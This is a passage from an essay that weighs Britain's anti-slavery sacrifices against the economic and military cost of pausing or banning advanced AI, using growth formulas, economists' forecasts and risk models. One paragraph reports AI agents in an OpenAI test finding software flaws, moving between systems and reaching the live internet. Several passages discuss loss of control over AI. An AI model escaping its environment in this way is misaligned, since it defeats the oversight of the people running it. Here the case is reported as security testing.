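Until November 1844, Britain charged the same prohibitive duty on sugar grown by free workers in Java as on sugar grown by slaves in Cuba. A tariff aimed at slavery would have distinguished between them, so for most of the eleven years the law looked like ordinary colonial protection. Parliament then lowered the duty on foreign sugar grown without slaves. From March 1845, the duty on slave-grown sugar was 49 shillings higher than the duty on colonial sugar. Nine of those shillings protected the colonies against all foreign growers, and the other 40 applied only to slave-grown sugar. The tariff was by then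 mainly an anti-slavery measure, but this version lasted less than eighteen months.

One way to estimate the moral part of the cost is to count only the years after 1841, when Parliament rejected cheaper sugar largely because of slavery. At Kaufmann and Pape's rate of £5 million to £5.5 million a year, five years comes to £25 million to £27.5 million. The £24 million that opponents of the change cited in 1846 may cover roughly the same five years. Counting only these years lowers the sugar line in the table from 0.24 to about 0.11 percent, and the range for the real loss from 0.4–1 percent to roughly 0.3–0.8 percent.

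That probably attributes too little of the cost to the anti-slavery campaign. The old preference had cost consumers little while the West Indies produced more sugar than Britain needed, because planters had to sell the surplus abroad at the foreign price. After emancipation, output fell, the surplus disappeared, and the duties became expensive. The same tariff would have cost much less without emancipation, so some of the cost before 1841 should also be counted as part of the anti-slavery effort. Nobody can divide it exactly, because neither the tariff nor the shortage alone would have raised prices so much.

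In 1846 Lord John Russell's new Whig government tried again. Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition to the bill, insisted that ordinary people would "cheerfully consent to pay the additional penny per pound" to avoid slave-grown sugar. Some of the bill's supporters admitted that it would encourage the slave trade and called this a necessary evil. Others said that continental Europe would buy the sugar anyway. Peel, who had brought down a government on this issue five years earlier, now argued that free labour could defeat slavery only by competing with it.

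The bill passed by 265 votes to 135, with support from both Whigs and Tories. The duty on slave-grown sugar fell by two-thirds at once, in August 1846. Absell shows that colonial sugar kept a small advantage until 1854, though Kaufmann and Pape date equal duties to 1846. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the bill's passage was the only time in the later campaign that mass agitation for another cause defeated the abolitionists.

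Absell attributes 57 percent of British consumers' gain from the change in sugar duties to sugar from Brazil and Cuba. Planters there expanded production and bought more captives, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record level of the 1780s. Kaufmann and Pape think the change in duties was largely responsible. Britain had given up a part of its policy that cost households money every week but kept the naval patrol, which was cheap. For several years it was therefore using about thirty ships to try to stop a trade that its own demand for sugar was encouraging.

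Britain as a whole gained much less than its consumers did. Absell estimates that the overall effect on the British economy was between a loss of 0.15 percentage points and a gain of 0.05, because the West Indies lost heavily. If that is right, Parliament gave up an important restraint for almost no national gain. Parliament acted because the change benefited many voters and consumers, who could see the price of sugar, and because it could bring in more revenue.

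### Slave-grown cotton

Parliament never placed a comparable restriction on cotton, although slaves grew most of what British mills used. Just before the American Civil War, about four-fifths of Britain's raw cotton came from the United States. Cotton goods made up nearly two-fifths of British exports, and exports were worth around a fifth of national income. Foreign sales of cotton goods therefore equaled 7 or 8 percent of national income, though part of that paid for the raw cotton. West Indian sugar had been worth at most 4 percent of national income when Britain began its campaign.

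Abolitionists' objections to slave-grown sugar applied equally to cotton, since buying either made slavery more profitable. But a duty on Cuban sugar helped British colonies that grew sugar, while Britain had no colonial supply that could quickly replace American cotton. Refusing slave-grown cotton would also have closed mills in the industrial towns, where many of the abolitionists' supporters lived. When the American Civil War cut off most of the cotton supply after 1861, hundreds of thousands of people in Lancashire needed relief.

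Refusing American cotton might not have helped the people who grew it, because planters could have looked for other buyers. It would also have put Britain in conflict with the United States, which it was already struggling to persuade on the right of search. These were reasonable grounds for caution, but similar objections applied to excluding Cuban and Brazilian sugar, which continental Europe was ready to buy. Britain acted against sugar for a time but never seriously tried to do the same with cotton. The most obvious difference is that giving up cotton would have done more damage to Britain's own economy.

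The cotton trade therefore weakens the claim that moral conviction generally overrode economic interest. Britain gave up one large business based on slavery while a larger one kept growing. The 1.8 percent measures what Britain sacrificed where it chose to act, and in some of those areas its own industry could keep running.

### Small steps and known prices

A government could also restrain AI in small steps. It might begin by licensing the most powerful systems, later limit their size, and only then agree to a pause. The British campaign suggests that a state can end up giving up more this way than it would have accepted at the start. Each step puts officials in charge of continuing the policy and adds a public commitment that leaders don't want to abandon. But governments can also undo a restraint in steps, as Parliament did with the sugar duties between 1844 and 1854.

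People are saying more in advance about the cost of limiting AI than they did about the cost of ending the slave trade. Abolitionists could tell Parliament that the losses would be small and that other countries would follow, and for a while nobody could prove them wrong. Companies and investors already publish large forecasts of what advanced AI will earn, so even a modest first step would start an argument about how much money stopping would forgo in total. The forecasts may be wrong, but a government would find it hard to agree to broad limits without considering them.

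Parliament accepted only some of the losses it knew about in advance. It paid the large indemnity of 1833, a fixed sum that secured a definite result. It dropped the sugar restriction, which had no end date and uncertain benefits. A pause on AI with a set length and clear conditions for ending it would resemble the indemnity more closely than an indefinite ban would. The comparison is imperfect because a pause might still delay some gains long after it ended.

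Whether people can see what they are missing also matters. Britons could not see most of the business they lost to abolition, but cheap foreign sugar passed through their ports on its way to the continent. If the whole world halted advanced AI, people would have only forecasts of what they had given up. If one country stopped alone, its citizens could see foreigners using better medicines or cheaper services, and its politicians would face the kind of pressure that ended the sugar duties.

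## The economic returns from AI in the same unit

Kaufmann and Pape state Britain's loss as a share of national income, averaged over sixty years. Economists usually forecast AI's effect as a change in the growth rate. To compare the two, we have to convert the percentage points that advanced AI would add to annual growth into an average share of income forgone.

Giving up even a small amount of annual growth eventually means losing a large share of national income, because each year the country's income falls further below what it would have been. A country that gives up a fixed share of its income loses only that share each year.

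### From lost growth to lost income

Suppose advanced AI would raise a country's growth by g a year, and the country holds back. After t years it has only a fraction e^(−gt) of the income it could have had, so in that year it forgoes a share of 1 − e^(−gt). Averaging this share over T years gives:

average annual loss = 1 − (1 − e^(−gT))/(gT)

- g is the extra growth as a decimal, so 1 percentage point is 0.01.
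- T is the number of years for which the country gives it up.
- e is a constant, about 2.718, and e^(−gT) is the country's income in the last year as a fraction of what it would have been with AI.
- (1 − e^(−gT))/(gT) is the average of that fraction over the whole period. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the average share lost.

The growth that would have happened anyway drops out, because it raises both incomes in the same proportion.

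If AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth for sixty years, gT is 0.6 and e^(−0.6) is 0.549. Then (1 − 0.549)/0.6 is 0.752, so the annual loss averages about 25 percent of the income the country would have had with AI. The table shows the same percentage for other values.

| Extra growth given up | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 points | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
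| 1 point | 4.8 | 9.4 | 25 |
| 10 points | 37 | 57 | 83 |

The British figure of 1.8 percent is therefore equivalent to losing only 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. If Britain's actual loss was 0.4 to 1 percent, the equivalent is 0.01 to 0.03 points.

The larger percentages depend on whether the loss is divided by the income a country would have had or by the income it has. If a country gives up 1 percentage point of annual growth for sixty years, the loss is 45 percent of the income it would have had and 82 percent of the income it has. For a loss of 2 percent, the choice hardly matters. No one would need to become poorer than they are now, because an economy that grew at 2 percent a year without advanced AI would still more than triple in sixty years.

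An average also doesn't show how quickly the loss grows. At 0.06 points, the yearly loss takes thirty years to reach 1.8 percent. At 1 point, it takes less than two years, and at 10 points, a little over two months.

### The cost of a delay

A pause costs less than a ban, because the extra growth eventually comes. If a delay of D years only shifts the path, so that the country later grows just as fast as it would have, the lasting loss is:

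lasting loss = 1 − e^(−gD)

A two-year delay costs a country about 2 percent of its income if AI adds 1 percentage point to annual growth, and about 18 percent if it adds 10 points. The loss builds up during the delay and then stays at that level for as long as the country remains two years behind. Even at 1 point, the delay would cost slightly more each year than the British campaign did, and that loss could continue for more than sixty years.

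If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the AI Futures Project's proposed delay to 2040 would last ten years. The lasting loss would be about 10 percent if AI would add 1 percentage point to annual growth, and about 63 percent if it would add 10.

These figures assume that AI raises growth indefinitely. If it gives the economy a single boost and growth then returns to normal, a country that waits two years gets the whole boost two years late and catches up completely. The cost of a pause therefore depends on both the size of the extra growth and how long it lasts.

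### Low forecasts

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He assumed a decade of what he considered realistic adoption and judged that most of the tasks AI could then affect were of low value or hard to automate reliably. His estimate is now useful mainly for showing how a sceptic assessed the AI available in 2024.

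If those gains stopped accumulating after ten years but the economy kept the ones already made, giving them up would cost an average of 0.6 percent of income a year over sixty years, a third of the British figure. If they kept accumulating for all sixty years, the average cost would be 2.1 percent.

Other modest forecasts of the gains from AI already exceed what Britain paid. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 projection from the Wharton Budget Model that AI will make American GDP 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075. If the gain grows in a straight line between those dates, it averages about 2.2 percent over fifty years. The paper also cites the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth for ten years in the most exposed economies. Even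 if AI added nothing more to growth after that decade, the gain would average 4 to 11 percent over sixty years.

### What economists expect now

Karger and colleagues ran their own survey from October 2025 to February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

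The respondents first forecast the American economy based on their own expectations about AI. They then forecast it again under each of three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the most advanced, called the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. The economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance.

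The forecasters' median estimate for GDP growth was 2.5 percent a year, close to the recent average. They pointed out that businesses had taken decades to benefit fully from electricity and computers, and expected an ageing population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. In the rapid scenario, their median was 3.5 percent a year for the late 2040s, and the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their ordinary forecast. A country that gave up the difference would lose income each year, averaging about 10 percent until 2050, or about 25 percent over sixty years if the gap in growth rates stayed at 1 percentage point.

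Comparing those two forecasts doesn't give the cost of stopping AI, because the ordinary forecast already includes the AI progress economists think likely. The productivity forecast is a better guide to what that progress is worth. The median economist expected productivity growth to rise from about 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent by 2050, an increase that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI. An extra half a point a year for sixty years is worth 14 percent of income. Even under the ordinary forecast, then, stopping AI would mean a sacrifice about eight times Britain's.

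The AI specialists expected faster growth. Their median forecast for the late 2040s was 3 percent overall and 5.3 percent in the rapid scenario, and the gap of 2.3 points is worth 46 percent over sixty years. But opinions varied more within each group than between groups. Forecasters disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent.

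### Weak links

The main argument for modest growth is that production depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still needs people to nurse its patients. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks they explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives.

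Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much weak links matter. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, while everything else stays the same. GDP then rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0 the tasks cannot substitute for each other, and as σ approaches 1 the GDP gain from perfect automation grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3. At that value, perfectly automating all the work that someone could do at a computer, which makes up roughly a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 GDP more than triples. A country that gave up this automation would therefore lose 16, 33 or 70 percent of its potential income, depending on σ.

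They also built a model in which automation speeds up research, and research leads to more automation. In one version, AI continues the pattern of past automation across American business, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above their previous trend. If the extra growth builds up steadily, giving it up would cost an average of about 4 percent of income a year until 2060. The average up to 2040 would be lower, and probably below the British figure.

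In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Incomes reach 2.4 times their trend by 2040, so a country without AI would lose 58 percent of its potential income in that year. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth above 4 percent, but the American economy grew by an average of 2.4 percent from 2021 to 2025, according to Karger and colleagues.

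Some critics think even the fast version is too slow. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. By contrast, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds strong reasons to expect small effects in the medium term. It relies mainly on a recent article by Jones, who also writes that AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Small medium-term effects are compatible with that prediction if the large gains come late.

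### Explosive growth

If AI could do nearly everything people do, including research, the weak links would disappear. Karger and colleagues cite work by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year in this scenario. They also cite a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation, physical limits and failures to control AI among the things that could prevent it.

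Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models such accelerations. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI take over a growing share of work. Output rises, and part of the increase pays for more investment in AI. Users can explore a range of scenarios by changing the assumptions, including limits on energy and on how fast companies can build. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the models that allow explosive growth. In its fast scenarios, giving up the gains from AI would be a far larger sacrifice than Britain's.

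In GATE's basic version, a single planner with perfect foresight chooses all investment, so AI probably spreads faster than real companies and governments would allow. The model also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI. The cost of restraint is therefore the difference between a GATE scenario and another in which AI stops improving. Subtracting the usual 2 percent of growth instead would understate that cost.

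The table puts the forecasts in order of the income a country would forgo. The last row assumes 2 percent growth without AI.

| Forecast | Effect of AI | Period | Average income forgone (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, gains stop after a decade | 0.07 points | 60 years | 0.6 |
| Acemoglu, gains continue | 0.07 points | 60 years | 2.1 |
| Wharton Budget Model | GDP 3.7 percent larger by 2075 | 50 years | 2.2 |
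| Weak-links model, slow version | Incomes 13 percent higher by 2060 | To 2060 | 4 |
| OECD, gains stop after a decade | 0.4–1.3 points | 60 years | 4–11 |
| Economists' expected productivity gain | 0.5 points | 60 years | 14 |
| Economists, rapid scenario against expected | 1 point | 60 years | 25 |
| AI specialists, rapid scenario against expected | 2.3 points | 60 years | 46 |
| Korinek's scenario | 16 points | 60 years | 90 |

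Only the first row falls below the British figure. The next two are slightly above it, and every forecast in which AI adds half a point or more for several decades is far above it. Governments also expect military power from AI, which would be in addition to these economic gains.

### What a ban on superintelligence would keep

These figures are closest to the cost of a ban on all further AI progress. A ban on superintelligence alone would cost only the growth it prevented, so g in the formula should exclude any growth that existing AI would still provide.

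The low forecasts are of little use for estimating this cost. Acemoglu estimated the gains from adopting the kind of AI that existed in 2024, and a ban on superintelligence would preserve nearly all of those gains. The explosive forecasts depend on AI that can replace people at almost everything, which such a ban might rule out. Someone who expects little economic gain from superintelligence can therefore think a ban would cost almost nothing, even if today's AI turns out to be worth a lot.

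Supporters of a ban argue that most of the benefits would remain. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes keeping what it calls Tool AI, which includes systems that are very good at a narrow job and general ones that answer questions without acting on their own. Aguirre thinks people have barely begun to use the AI that already exists, and that researchers with better tools could make most of the discoveries people hope for. "We may lose surprisingly little," he writes. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real loss.

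Aguirre's proposal is broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it also rules out autonomous AI that matches people across most tasks. In the economic models, that kind of AI produces explosive growth. If those models are right, his plan would give up most of the gain, and his estimate holds only if AI tools can raise growth nearly as much as AI that replaces workers can.

Robots are a large part of the disagreement. An optimist can argue that today's AI is already intelligent enough to run useful robots, and that only ordinary engineering and mass production remain. If so, growth could speed up for years after a halt in general AI. But a ban that limited computer chips would also make robots more expensive to develop, since companies train them partly in computer simulations. It would probably slow robots less than chatbots, because a shortage of real-world data holds robot makers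 back more than a shortage of computing power does.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 percent of American businesses' productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost if they had kept improving their machines but never given them any new tasks. If tasks are even harder to substitute than the estimate assumes, the loss is still at least 57 percent. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figures deserve caution.

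On this evidence, a rule that let companies improve AI only at the jobs it already does would give up most of the growth. A ban on superintelligence need not be so restrictive, since companies could still apply existing models to new jobs. The growth lost would depend largely on whether the law limited AI's abilities in general or only the most dangerous combination of them.

If AI would add a lot to growth, keeping part of that growth reduces the loss only modestly. Suppose an economy would grow at 10 percent a year with superintelligence, 5 percent with existing AI and 2 percent with neither. Giving up all AI would cost an average of 79 percent of income over sixty years, and giving up only superintelligence would still cost 68 percent. If AI would add little to growth, the loss from giving up only superintelligence is closer to Britain's. For example, if AI as a whole would add 1 percentage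 point to annual growth and existing systems could supply 0.94 points of that, a ban on superintelligence would cost 1.8 percent of income.

### How much risk extra growth can justify

Large losses can still be worth accepting if they prevent something worse. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how great a risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his main model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculates the risk at which people would be equally well off with or without AI. If the risk is any higher, a rational society gives up the AI.

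The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number for risk aversion. When this number is near 1, each doubling of income adds about the same amount to well-being. At 2 or more, well-being approaches a maximum as income grows. The table gives the cutoffs in percent. Jones also considers an extreme case, a singularity in which incomes immediately become infinite.

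| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Singularity | 10 percent growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 | 93 | 57 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 |

With risk aversion of 2, even infinite income justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. Jones assumes that Americans value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so additional consumption can account for at most one-seventh of the value of the future. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway, which leaves 7.1 percent for AI to add.

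The cutoff rises steeply if AI also helps people live longer, because longer lives offset the risk of death. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on how much AI improves medicine. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the extinction risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Both estimates are above the 4.9 percent cutoff that applies without longer lives and far below the 29 percent cutoff that applies with them.

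Giving up 8 percentage points of growth for sixty years costs 79 percent of income on average, more than forty times the British figure. In Jones's model, that sacrifice is still the rational choice for a society that has risk aversion of 2, believes the risk is 5 percent and expects no medical gains. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post that extends his paper for effective altruists, adds the option of pausing to work on safety and allows for growth without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for taking large risks, so the more growth a partial ban preserves, the less reason there is to take those risks for the rest.

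### How much to spend on safety

A society could also go ahead with AI and pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates the best amount. His main case runs as follows:

1. AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk.
2. American agencies value an average life at about $10 million. After allowing for the ten years that pass first, Jones puts the value of the life still ahead at roughly 120 times a year's consumption.
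3. Removing half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.5 percent of 120, or 0.6 of a year's income.
4. Spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. Each further year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left.
5. Jones solves for the point at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly another dollar of consumption. He gets 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

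With a risk of 0.5 percent, Jones calculates that spending 8.3 percent of GDP is justified. When he varies all the assumptions at random, the average is 8.1 percent, and about a third of the cases justify no spending. He also gives a rough lower bound of 1.8 percent, which matches the British figure by coincidence.

The main case fails a simple check in dollars. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so 15.8 percent of it for ten years is roughly $134,000. Spending that much lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation in this March 2025 version appears to weigh the benefit against one year of lower consumption, although people would consume less for ten years.

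If one counts all ten years, the best amount to spend on a 1 percent risk is zero. The same equation gives about 8 percent of GDP for a 5 percent risk and about 16 percent for a 10 percent risk. The surveyed AI researchers named risks of 5 and 10 percent, so very large spending can still be rational for someone who accepts their estimates. Jones wanted to show that smaller risks were enough to justify such spending, but under this calculation they are not.

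A pause would be a greater sacrifice than safety spending with the same average yearly cost, because the spending can stop after ten years. Giving up 3.5 points of growth a year for ten years would also cost an average of 15.8 percent of income during the decade, but it would then leave the country with about 30 percent less income than it could have had, for as long as it stayed behind.

Weak links also delay the large gains from AI, because most human tasks have to be automated before growth takes off. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may bring the dangers forward, since someone could use AI to attack a single one, such as the financial system. If he is right, the early years of a pause would sacrifice little income and might still prevent serious harm.

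### Why states may not do what is rational

Jones calculates what a society should do if it could decide as one person. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a post suggesting changes to his work, calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if!" Real governments answer to voters, companies and legislators who disagree about the risk and would bear different shares of the cost.

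A single country also controls only part of the danger. In Jones's spending model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if spending can remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. A government that expects other countries to build the same AI may reasonably think its own spending would remove that little. Each country deciding alone could then have no good reason to hold back, even though the world as a whole does. Jones notes that AI companies' actions affect many people outside the companies, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient.

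Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments spend less on preventing disasters than their own standard cost-benefit analysis would justify, even without special concern for future generations. If they are right, the fact that a sacrifice passes a cost-benefit test is weak evidence that a government will make it.

Jones's main comparison, the Covid-19 pandemic, supports the same conclusion. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. But the loss was brief, and much of it came from individuals who stayed at home to avoid a danger they could see. An earlier model by Jones and two colleagues, which assumed a somewhat higher death rate, found that Americans should have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths altogether.

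## Military returns and rival powers

A state that held back on AI could lose military power as well as income, and a rival that carried on could gain both. Realists, the international relations theorists who think states must put their own security first, see this risk as a reason to avoid costly moral projects altogether. Kaufmann and Pape discuss the realist objection at length because Britain seems to be a counterexample.

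### The realist objection

On the realist view, a state may pursue a moral aim abroad only if doing so poses no risk to its security. It should never offend a country with significant military power that might have to choose sides in a future war. It should also never let its wealth fall relative to other states', because military power depends on wealth.

A costly moral action could meet these conditions only if every important military power took part and all of them sacrificed equally. Kaufmann and Pape call this almost impossibly difficult. They point out that even if Britain, France and the United States had suppressed the slave trade together, Prussia, Russia and Austria would have gained on all three by staying out.

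Britain broke the realists' rules by paying nearly the whole cost and quarrelling with two major powers, but those rules forbid so much that breaking them proves little. Norway breaks them too, since its foreign aid makes it slightly poorer relative to its neighbours, and nobody thinks this puts the country in danger. A more plausible version of the objection is that states refuse moral sacrifices that would leave them seriously exposed to a rival. Britain is a counterexample to that only if its sacrifice left it that exposed.

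### Why Britain could afford to fall behind

In October 1805 the Royal Navy destroyed French and Spanish sea power at Trafalgar, sixteen months before the Commons voted to end the slave trade. Britain was also gradually taking France's overseas colonies. Napoleon still dominated the Continent, and beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz in December 1805. But without a fleet to match the Royal Navy, he could not easily attack Britain or its empire.

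The business Britain gave up was of little military use to the countries that took it over. Some foreign merchants and planters became rich, but their countries did not gain a weapon that could defeat the Royal Navy. By the 1830s the main beneficiaries were Cuba, a Spanish colony, and Brazil, a weak state, so Britain had little to fear from their growth.

The loss also did not compound. If the campaign cost Britain 1.8 percent of its income every year, a rival that paid nothing gained a one-time advantage of about 2 percent over Britain and kept it. A rival whose economy grew 1 percentage point faster each year because of AI would be ahead by about 10 percent after ten years and 82 percent after sixty.

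Sea power also helped Britain make other countries comply, as when it sent warships into Brazilian harbours. A weaker state with the same convictions could have left the slave trade itself, but it could not have used that kind of force.

### Which countries Britain confronted

Some foreigners suspected that Britain wanted to search ships for slaves as a way to control ocean trade. Their suspicion led to several disputes, and the outcomes depended heavily on the other country's strength.

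| Years | Country | What Britain did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839–42 | Portugal | Searched Portuguese ships without consent | Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty |
| 1841 | United States | Claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were entitled to it | Britain backed down after a war scare |
| 1841–45 | France | Stopped French merchant ships under an agreement of 1831 | Britain agreed to suspend the agreement |
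| 1850 | Brazil | Entered harbours, burned slave ships and pursued slavers inland | Brazil outlawed the trade |
| 1858 | United States, over Cuba | Began to act against slavers in Cuban waters | Britain withdrew for fear that the United States would seize Cuba |

The French dispute lasted longest. French newspapers routinely accused Britain of bad motives, and in 1845 several warned that Britain would stir up slave revolts in French colonies if the two countries went to war. That year William Hutt asked the Commons how Britons would feel if American or Russian warships chased and burned British smuggling ships. Members therefore knew that the campaign was offending other naval powers.

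Kaufmann and Pape conclude that international politics had "only a very slight impact at the margins" of British behaviour. This is true of Britain's decision to continue the campaign, but less true of how Britain carried it out. Britain used force against Brazil but gave way to France and the United States. Slavers could avoid British searches by flying the American flag until 1862, when the United States agreed to mutual searches. Although Britain had the strongest navy in the world, it let this continue for decades rather than risk a major war.

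The British record therefore fits the weaker version of the realist objection fairly well. Britain accepted economic losses and diplomatic friction for a moral aim, but it avoided measures that might have led to war with a strong rival.

### The Crimean War

Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the campaign also helped to cause the Crimean War of 1853–56, in which Britain and France fought Russia. About 20,000 British servicemen died in that war, four times as many Britons as died in the campaign. Attributing even a small share of those deaths to the campaign would add a lot to its death toll.

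Their argument has four steps:

1. Britain and France backed opposite sides in a crisis over Egyptian influence in Syria in 1840, and the search dispute made it harder for them to become friends again.
2. Having lost France as an ally, Britain sought an alliance with Russia in 1845, although it saw Russia as its most serious rival.
3. This led Tsar Nicholas I to believe that Britain would not side with France against him.
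4. He therefore put more pressure on the Ottoman Empire than he otherwise would have, and the pressure led to war.

The dates cause problems for this account. Nicholas reached his understanding with British ministers on a visit to London in 1844, the year before Britain and France suspended their search agreement. The understanding was an informal promise to consult each other if the Ottoman Empire collapsed, much less than an alliance. Britain's relations with France had also begun to improve by then. Queen Victoria visited the French king in 1843, during the search dispute. The two governments fell out again in 1846 over royal marriages in Spain.

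The argument is probably right that Nicholas misjudged Britain. But he had other reasons to take risks, and the quarrel that led to war began between France and Russia over Christian holy places in Palestine. Britain then fought as France's ally, so the search dispute had not done lasting damage to their ability to work together. The campaign was at most a minor cause of the war, so it is reasonable to leave the war's costs out of the total.

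### What a lead in AI could be worth

AI differs from sugar because a state that holds back might let a rival gain a weapon. The major powers are tempted by what Hunt calls "a decisive military advantage", one that a rival could not overcome.

The best current evidence that advanced AI has military value comes from computer security. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its own research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that one flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers.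 OpenAI was testing its defences, but a military could use the same skills to attack an enemy's networks.

AI might also help a state read its rivals' secrets. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* mentions speculation that leading models have made mathematical breakthroughs that could undermine some kinds of encryption. That speculation was unconfirmed at the end of November 2026.

The main argument that a lead in AI could be decisive is that AI could speed up research. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). With ordinary weapons such a lead would mean little, because armed forces take years to buy new equipment and learn to use it. But if the leader's AI made research ten times as fast, the leader would make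 five years' worth of progress in six months, while its rival was still catching up to where the leader had started. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human help but may be able to soon.

A lead is decisive only if a state can turn it into usable power before its rival catches up. Factories need time to build weapons, however good the designs are, and a rival could steal the leading model. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computers to make such theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate, or attack the leader's data centres before the lead became too large. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

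These are good reasons to doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive, but a government may not want to rely on them. Even a small chance that a rival would gain lasting military dominance is a much greater danger than anything Britain accepted when it let Cuba and Brazil sell more sugar. This danger is also hard to express as a percentage of national income, so the comparison with the British figure leaves out what may be the largest risk of acting alone.

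### What changes if rivals also hold back

If two rivals hold back together, neither need fall behind. Suppose a country gives up growth of a per year and its rival gives up b. After T years, the country's income relative to its rival's has changed by a factor of:

e^(−(a − b)T)

If both give up the same amount, a − b is zero and their relative position stays the same, however much income they forgo. The same applies to any measure of military strength that would grow at a steady rate.

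Equal sacrifices are hard to arrange. The leading country probably expects to gain more from AI, so it would give up more in a complete halt. Its rival may object that a halt would make the lead permanent. Countries outside the agreement could gain relative to both, as Prussia, Russia and Austria could have done in the realists' example, although this matters less while few countries can build the most advanced systems.

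The Continuations blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data-centre capacity they build. It argues that AI able to improve itself would need huge amounts of new capacity, so even a rough limit would delay it significantly. Each country would declare its largest data centres, which satellites can see. Inspectors would track advanced chips, which only a few suppliers can make, and would visit sites at short notice.

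Such a limit could fail if companies built better AI with the capacity they already had, because better software is much harder to detect than a data centre. Inspections could also cause suspicion. French and American critics thought Britain was using the search for slave ships as an excuse to control trade, and Chinese officials could similarly suspect American inspectors of looking for industrial secrets.

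Continuations argues that a slowdown would benefit every AI company, because their customers will need years to make full use of current models. If this is right, companies keep racing mainly because they fear losing their position, and they would lose little from a joint limit. The post concedes that share prices would probably fall.

### A system nobody controls

The other reply to the realist objection is Hunt's warning that winning the race may be worthless, because the winner could lose control of its own military systems. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, similarly wrote in November 2026 that even an AI perfectly aligned with its makers' aims "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

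A simple example shows how this changes a government's choice. Suppose dominating a rival is worth 1 to a country, being dominated is worth −1, and losing control of AI is worth −10 to everyone. If only one country builds superintelligence, the chance of losing control is 10 percent. If both race, each is equally likely to win, but the chance of losing control is higher because they take less care.

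| What happens | Average result for our country |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 |
| Only our country builds it | −0.1 |
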